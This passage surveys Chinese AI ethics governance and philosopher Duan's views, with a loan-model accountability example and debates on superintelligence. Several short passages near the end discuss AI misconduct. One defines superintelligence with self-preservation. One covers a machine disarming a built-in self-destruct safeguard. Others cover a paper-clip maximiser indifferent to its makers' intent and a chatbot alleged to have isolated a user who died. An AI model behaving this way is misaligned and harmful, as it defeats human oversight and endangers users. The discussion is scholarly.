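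The Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence followed in September 2021. They cover management, research and development, supply, and use. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners lists their six principles as human well-being, fairness and justice, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and ethical literacy. The norms are guidance and carry no penalties of their own.

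On 20 March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy document, Opinions on Strengthening the Ethical Governance of Science and Technology, and told every region and department to act on it. The document puts ethics first and prevention before punishment, and it calls for legislation in fields such as the life sciences.

The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), in force since December 2023, turned much of this into procedure. Institutions doing sensitive research must have an ethics committee. If a project involves an activity on a list of high-risk ones, outside experts must review it again after the committee approves it. The list includes some human embryo research, as well as highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. The authorities can change the list as needed, which is close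 to Duan's idea of a norm that binds people now and remains open to revision.

In 2025, the legal scholar Zhu Yue explained in the *Xinmin Evening News* the separate draft measures for AI that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments had put out for public comment (Zhu 2025). Article 9 makes universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for the ethics of their own AI work, and those with the means should set up a committee. Under Article 15, reviewers look at fairness, controllability, transparency, staff qualifications and whether responsibility can be traced. Developers must keep logs of data, algorithms and models so that failures can be traced to the stage and person responsible. Article 21 keeps the second review by experts for high-risk autonomous systems.

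These measures concern ethics review. China still had no general AI law in June 2026, when the *Twenty-First Century* essay appeared, but the essay reports that the authorities had committed to drafting one.

Zhu points out that the draft places duties on organisations, but individuals may become addicted to AI or use it to "revive" a dead relative. This gap matters for deep technologization because these changes happen over months of use, after the review is over. A committee can check whether a system is fair and traceable without considering how living with it affects people.

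Duan took part in this process as a commentator. An editor's note printed with Wang and Gao's article records a wave of conferences after the March 2022 opinions, the first within eleven days. Duan's essay, titled as three reflections on ethics governance in the age of deep technologization, appeared in the same period, in July 2022. That November he spoke at China's annual World Internet Conference. China Daily's *Quotable quotes from tech moguls at 2022 World Internet Conference* (2022) quotes him as saying that data and algorithms had caused "unprecedented value conflicts" and reports his call for dialogue across disciplines and cultures about the ethical basis of digital technology and AI.

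As far as the record shows, other people drafted the rules. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report by the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, names Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as members of the science ministry's AI governance committee. It describes Duan as one of China's most prominent thinkers on the ethics of AI and big data, but mentions no role for him in writing the rules.

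### Does the debate stop where the state's interests begin?

MERICS describes a Chinese debate that includes companies, academics and the public but stays "within the strict limits of the party-state's goals and interests". The leadership ranks security and stability above privacy and individual rights. It claims to be the only legitimate representative of the collective, and ethical discussion of algorithms starts from the collective's interest. As a result, data protection rules restrict companies but leave the government almost free to use citizens' data for policing. MERICS accepts that concern about ethics is often genuine, but it exists alongside mass surveillance and the ethnic profiling of Uyghurs.

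This is a serious problem for Duan in particular. If the deepest risks lie in the structure of the sociotechnical system, that structure includes the police and security agencies, which are among its most powerful parts. None of his five proposals mentions them, and his abstract treats the state as the body making progress on governance.

The best reply from his own writings is that his concepts apply to the state too. In 2008 he criticised the filtering of neutral information, and in 2021 he warned against "machine bureaucracies". MERICS itself notes that he calls for public participation and oversight on ethics. If norms are assumptions that the groups concerned keep revising, the official norm of putting security first should be open to revision too. Public pressure has also had some effect in China. In a 2019 survey cited by MERICS, more than 70% of respondents worried about privacy as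 facial recognition spread, and tighter rules on biometric data followed.

The reply shows that a reader can use Duan's ideas to criticize the state, which has some value where open criticism is risky, but it doesn't show that Duan has done so on the matters MERICS raises. The tighter rules also fit MERICS's account fairly well, since they bind the safari park and the residential compound, while cameras for public security remain lawful.

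### Are the concepts too vague to use?

The other criticism comes from inside the field. Wang Shuo, a doctoral student at Tsinghua, thinks the study of science and technology ethics has grown faster than its concepts. He counts 7,103 articles on the subject in leading Chinese journals up to 2024. About one and a half times as many appeared in the six years after the gene-editing scandal as in all earlier years together. "Science and technology ethics" can refer to honesty in research, to the risks of a particular technology, or to the ethics of a whole society shaped by technology, and authors shift from one meaning to another.

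The policy term has the same weakness. Wang Guoyu (2023), in *Three Levels of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology*, finds three meanings in it: dealing with ethical violations, using ethics as a tool to govern technology, and governing technology ethically. Duan's proposals draw on at least the last two, since his boundaries for inquiry use ethics as a tool and his open mechanisms concern how to govern ethically. Deep technologization is also vague, as its use in the medical paper shows.

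Wang Shuo's second complaint, about method, is that Chinese work on the subject grew out of philosophy and so deals mainly in abstract principles, which have not helped much in practice. Between 2016 and 2022, organisations around the world issued more than 200 sets of AI guidelines and recommendations, but these led to few concrete measures. He wants researchers to use surveys, case studies, social media analysis and simulations. As a model, he mentions research that showed how algorithms control the work of food delivery riders.

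Duan can answer the first complaint fairly well. Wang Shuo asks authors to say which level they mean, but he doesn't object to breadth. His own central question for the field is how "we", including technology and nature, can live together in an age of science and technology, which is at least as broad as anything in Duan's work. Duan could meet Wang's demand by separating changes to human bodies and minds from changes to institutions, since a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

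Duan treats norms as working assumptions, which invites empirical research because people can check assumptions. According to MERICS, he also prefers work on the risks of specific applications to abstract prescriptions. The logs that Article 15 of the draft AI measures would require could provide some of the evidence, by showing where systems fail and whether reviewers had predicted the failures. Repeating Tsinghua's 2024 survey of 5,000 university students on their ethical literacy after a few years of teaching could provide evidence on his fourth proposal. But people can test a working assumption only if they say beforehand what result would make them give it up, and Duan's abstract doesn't specify such a result for any of the norms he recommends.

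## Generative AI and superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

In March 2024 Duan extended his questions about responsibility to banking with an article on large AI models in finance, the first in that month's issue of the Chinese journal *智能社会研究* ("Intelligent Society Studies"). Banks adapt these generative models, which are like the ones behind ChatGPT, to read accounts, answer customers or advise on credit. The article's title names two goals for governing them, "responsible" (负责任) and "accountable" (可问责).

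In ordinary use, a responsible bank takes care before anything goes wrong, and an accountable one has to explain itself afterwards and put things right. A bank could test its model thoroughly and still refuse to tell a customer why it turned her down, or compensate every victim of a mistake and leave the faulty model running.

### A loan decision

Suppose the owner of a noodle shop wants to borrow 100,000 yuan for a year. A technology company built the model, the bank adapted it to its own records, and a loan officer reads the model's advice before signing. At 8% interest, the bank earns 8,000 yuan if she repays. If it would lose 60,000 yuan on a default, and *p* is the probability that she defaults, lending pays only when

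8,000(1 − *p*) > 60,000*p*

which means that *p* must be below about 11.8%. The model estimates 13% and advises the officer to refuse.

In *Interpretability Risks of AI Models in Digital Finance Scenarios*, Zhang Runchi, Yue Zhonggang, Zhang Guofa and colleagues (2026) give four reasons why banks find such results hard to explain: the algorithms are complex, the data contain hidden biases, the modellers' aims differ from what supervisors want explained, and updates invalidate old explanations. In the shopkeeper's case, the modellers wanted an accurate *p*, but she wants a reason she can act on. If next month's version of the model puts her at 11%, the bank will lend to her, and this month's explanation will no longer apply. A generative model can also write a fluent justification that has little to do with how it arrived at 13%.

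The bias is harder to see because the bank knows who repaid only among the people it accepted. If its officers used to turn away most migrants from other provinces, its records contain few migrants who repaid, and the model may overestimate the risk of lending to them. Deleting the birthplace column may not help, because the model may still infer origin from an address or a phone number. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn about such proxies in lending in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan University report on which Duan advised. They ask for fairness, explanations, a right of appeal, privacy, proportionality and audits. An auditor could start by changing only the shopkeeper's address and checking whether the 13% changes.

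Duan's 2017 distinction between responsibility for design and responsibility for control helps to settle who must answer to her. The technology company is responsible for defects in the model it sold. The bank is responsible for choosing to use the model, for setting the cut-off, and for part of the design, since it adapted the model. The loan officer is in the worst position because he signs for a result he can hardly check.

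His signature may also weaken the shopkeeper's legal position. The Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse important decisions made solely by automated means, and the bank can reply that an officer made this one. The bank's records would show whether that is true. If officers follow the model's recommendation in 998 of 1,000 cases, their review probably adds very little.

In *The Mega Model of Finance*, Luo Shijie (2024) names data security and gaps in legal supervision as risks alongside unreliable algorithms. Luo recommends "functional" regulation, which supervises firms by what they do. A technology company that in effect assesses credit would then come under the rules for assessing credit, even if it never lends money. That would close a gap in accountability, since the shopkeeper has no contract with the company.

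### A mirror of human intelligence

Duan took a broader view of generative AI in another 2024 article, on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In the abstract, he writes that large language models have produced machine intelligence comparable to human intelligence, making AGI a goal people can keep approaching. He thinks the models reflect the structure of the world and offer insight into human behaviour. He also thinks that, by interacting with people, they become both a mirror of human intelligence and a "synthetic intelligence" based on human data.

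Duan's judgement about AGI has held up well, but the comparison of AI to a mirror has not. A mirror can show only what is put in front of it, and by late 2026 models had proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. "Synthetic intelligence" is the better description, because something made from human materials can still do new things.

In the same journal issue as the finance article, Wang Shijun draws on a 2019 article by Duan to describe data as a social mirror that both reveals and constructs the reality it represents. Generative AI can likewise both reveal and shape how people think. If students learn to write from a model, their essays will come to resemble its prose, and the next model may be trained on those essays.

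Duan concludes that humanists should explore how to make human intelligence more plastic (more able to change and develop) instead of worrying about whether AGI will harm people or imprison human nature. The English abstract contrasts this task with "fearing AGI's potential risks". The Chinese wording is milder, and there he objects to people who do nothing but worry. He does not estimate how likely a loss of control is or argue that the danger is small.

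Plasticity isn't obviously good in itself, because a mind that is easy to reshape is also easy to steer. Duan argued in 2008 that whoever directs people's attention can partly remake them. Wang Shijun expects that as people hand over more of their physical and mental abilities to machines, they will lose those abilities through disuse, which is also a kind of plasticity. Duan therefore needs to say who should do the reshaping. His earlier ethics of the self suggests that people should reshape themselves, but a worker whose employer requires her to use a model may have little say in it.

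### The Fudan report

The philosopher Yang Qingfeng and colleagues are much more alarmed in their report, which Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) released on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. CGAIG's *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI Officially Released* (2026) lists twelve writers, led by Yang, and nine expert advisers, including Duan.

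These advisers evidently don't agree with everything in the report. Yang and colleagues class value alignment, or making an AI system's behaviour accord with human values, as a problem engineers can handle. Duan's fellow adviser Liu Yongmou of Renmin University had called alignment "a dangerous attempt" in the title of a 2024 article. Duan's view of AI as a quasi-subject, without will or self-consciousness, is also hard to reconcile with how Yang and colleagues define superintelligence. The word usually refers to AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, but they add first-person experience, self-awareness and a capacity for self-preservation.

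They argue that current thinking about AI risk depends on three assumptions: that AI develops continuously from narrow systems to superintelligence, that experts can sort systems and risks into levels, and that AI is a tool. Yang had criticized the first assumption in *Reflections on the Continuity Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Exploration* (2025), where he compares AI's development to a rock that has cracked without splitting. He sees breaks when a tool turns into an agent, when a machine becomes a knower in its own right, and when AI's arrival changes the way human beings exist.

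Regulators normally identify a risk, estimate its size and then manage it. Yang and colleagues think this procedure will fail for superintelligence, because the danger would develop gradually between people and machines and change the people involved. To describe this, they draw on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who argued that people always live inside shared spaces that form them. A "bubble" holds two people who are close, such as a mother and child, a "globe" holds a nation or a religious community, and modern society is a "foam" of cells that touch but remain separate. A "spherical risk" is an instability inside a space that people share with AI.

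Their main example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and took his own life two months later. In the Chinese edition, Yang and colleagues write that the chatbot cut him off from the real world with a story about true love. They call the relationship a deformed bubble, in which one side had emotional needs and the other had no consciousness and could bear no responsibility. They present this account as fact, although the case is the subject of his father's lawsuit against Google.

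The example doesn't support their claim about superintelligence, because no one thinks Gemini was superintelligent in 2025. It does show that an ordinary commercial product can become dangerous through a long relationship with a user. Duan's account of the attention economy explains this without assuming a leap in the nature of existence, since a company profits when users find its product hard to leave. Regulators can also address the danger by ordinary means, as China has begun to do with its rules on human-like AI services.

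Yang and colleagues propose that humans and machines make ethical contracts. They call Thomas Hobbes's social contract "negative" because people enter it to escape violence and may leave once they are strong enough. Their own "positive" contract aims at a good life together. They also warn against a Faustian bargain in which humanity gives up its role as a reasoning and morally responsible being in return for productivity, accurate predictions and a false escape from blame.

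They start from the "smart contract" used on blockchains, a program that carries out an agreement automatically when a condition is met. They quote the legal scholar Michèle Finck, who points out that such a program is neither smart nor necessarily a contract. It cannot check whether a parcel has arrived, so someone has to enter that information. In their revised version, a system called "Ethicist AI" would watch for ethical conflicts, suspend them and refer them to people. An ethics committee would ensure that humans make the final decision.

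The system would use a four-valued logic. In the best-known logic of this kind, devised by Nuel Belnap, a statement can be true, false, both or neither. The statement "the bank should refuse this loan" is "both" if the default estimate supports it and a rule against discrimination opposes it. It is "neither" if the records contain nothing useful about the applicant. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that held that the bank should and should not refuse the loan could justify any decision. A four-valued program can register the conflict and wait for a person to resolve it.

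That design would be sensible for a bank but is much less convincing for a superintelligence. Yang and colleagues concede that a party to a negative contract may leave when it grows strong. A superintelligence would be the stronger party, and calling the contract positive doesn't give it a reason to stay.

The framework also raises the question of whose interests it serves. Yang and colleagues sort ethical issues by their effect on innovation, listing fairness among those that hinder it and "tech for good" among those that promote it. They trace a newer slogan from Tencent Research Institute, about reassuring the public and empowering people, back to "tech for good", and a companion volume to the report elaborates on it. Tencent is one of China's largest internet companies, and a classification that treats fairness as an obstacle to innovation and a company's slogan as an aid to it deserves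 the suspicion Duan showed towards such companies in 2008.

### Zhao Tingyang and human survival

In arguments about superintelligence, it is easy to confuse the danger that humanity will die out with the danger that human life will become something different. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, notes that philosophers call the threat an "existential problem", social scientists call it "ontological risk" and natural scientists call it "catastrophic risk". Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at CASS like Duan, has written about both dangers. Yang and colleagues borrow his idea of an "ontological event", which gives human life a new starting point. Zhao also thinks superintelligence could threaten human survival.

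In *The Bostrom of China?*, the researcher Jeff Ding summarises the essay in which Zhao makes this case. The title compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to make superintelligence a subject of academic debate. Zhao sets out baseline conditions for safety. People would need boundless energy, perhaps from extremely efficient solar power, so that they did not compete with the machines for it. The machines would need a kind of built-in bomb that would destroy them if they tried to change their own programming. Zhao also calls for a new kind of politics based on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), his conception of a world order that excludes nobody.

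The bomb is the weakest part, because a machine capable of rewriting itself might find a way to disarm it. Boundless energy would remove one motive for conflict but leave the others. A state that fears its rivals has little reason to slow down alone. The political proposal addresses this difficulty, but those rivals would first have to agree to the new order.

Duan's advice about plasticity does not answer Zhao. If a machine can destroy humanity, people need safeguards before they build it, and learning quickly afterwards won't save them. Duan could reply that fear of a future machine distracts from the companies and agencies that already have power over people. But Zhao's essay also covers self-driving cars, unemployment, AI weapons and estrangement between people, so worrying about survival hasn't stopped him from noticing present harms.

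### Xia Yonghong and value symbiosis

Xia Yonghong (2025), a philosopher at Beijing Normal University's Zhuhai campus, comes closer to Duan's question about how people should live with AI. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he sets out "value symbiosis" as an alternative to value alignment.

Xia distinguishes two ways a machine can fail to do what people want. A limited machine may not understand them, while a superintelligent one may understand perfectly and follow its own purposes. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Xia says any normal person would have understood the limits implied in the wish, so the magic was too stupid rather than too clever. He sees the same stupidity in Bostrom's story of a superintelligence that turns the universe into paper clips. But Bostrom's point is that the machine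 could know exactly what its makers meant and still not care, which is Xia's second kind of failure.

He then argues that alignment is undesirable. People disagree about values and change them over time, so aligning machines with one set could entrench the views of whoever is dominant and give more power to whoever operates the machines. This part of his argument fits Duan best, because Duan treats norms as provisional and has asked since 2008 who gains power from a technology.

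Xia's technical argument comes from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that common sense consists largely of skills that nobody can write down as facts. Xia illustrates this with a story by Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb are on the same cart. The first robot pulls out the cart with the bomb still on it. The second works through the consequences of moving the cart, relevant or not, until the bomb explodes. The third can tell which consequences are irrelevant, but it runs out of time sorting through them.

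Xia thinks people avoid this because they have vulnerable bodies, which make some things matter to them. This argument is now weak for mental work. By December 2026, models with no bodies often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and such tasks require telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. His example of nursing, where a carer adjusts her movements to a patient's slightest signals, still supports his argument better.

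To solve the problem, Xia would give machines fragile bodies that they must maintain, so that they develop values of their own. He admits that those values might be hostile to people, so he proposes two principles. Under mutual benefit, each side does better when the other flourishes. For example, machines might live in deserts and process data while people generate their electricity. Under mutual recognition, each side respects the other's values for their own sake. He adds the second principle because people fight over religion and politics even when they have enough to eat, a kind of conflict that Zhao's energy condition does not address.

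However, the idea of mutual benefit contains a contradiction. Xia says a superintelligence must not become more general in its abilities than humans, or it could stop depending on them. But a machine that stayed within this limit would hardly be a superintelligence, and one that exceeded it would not need human power stations.

Mutual recognition requires a machine with values that people can recognise. Duan holds that present AI has no values, and that a synthetic intelligence made from human data would acquire its own only if someone deliberately built it to. He can therefore ask why anyone should build one, a question Xia never properly answers. Xia describes an "innovation–risk spiral", in which people develop superintelligence to solve the problems of limited AI and then face new risks. He declines to choose between alignment and symbiosis because he thinks they suit different stages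 of technology. He writes that people must either stop innovating or press on and accept the consequences, and that hesitation is useless. Duan's idea of provisional norms allows people to go ahead with some technologies and hold back others while they find out what the technologies do.
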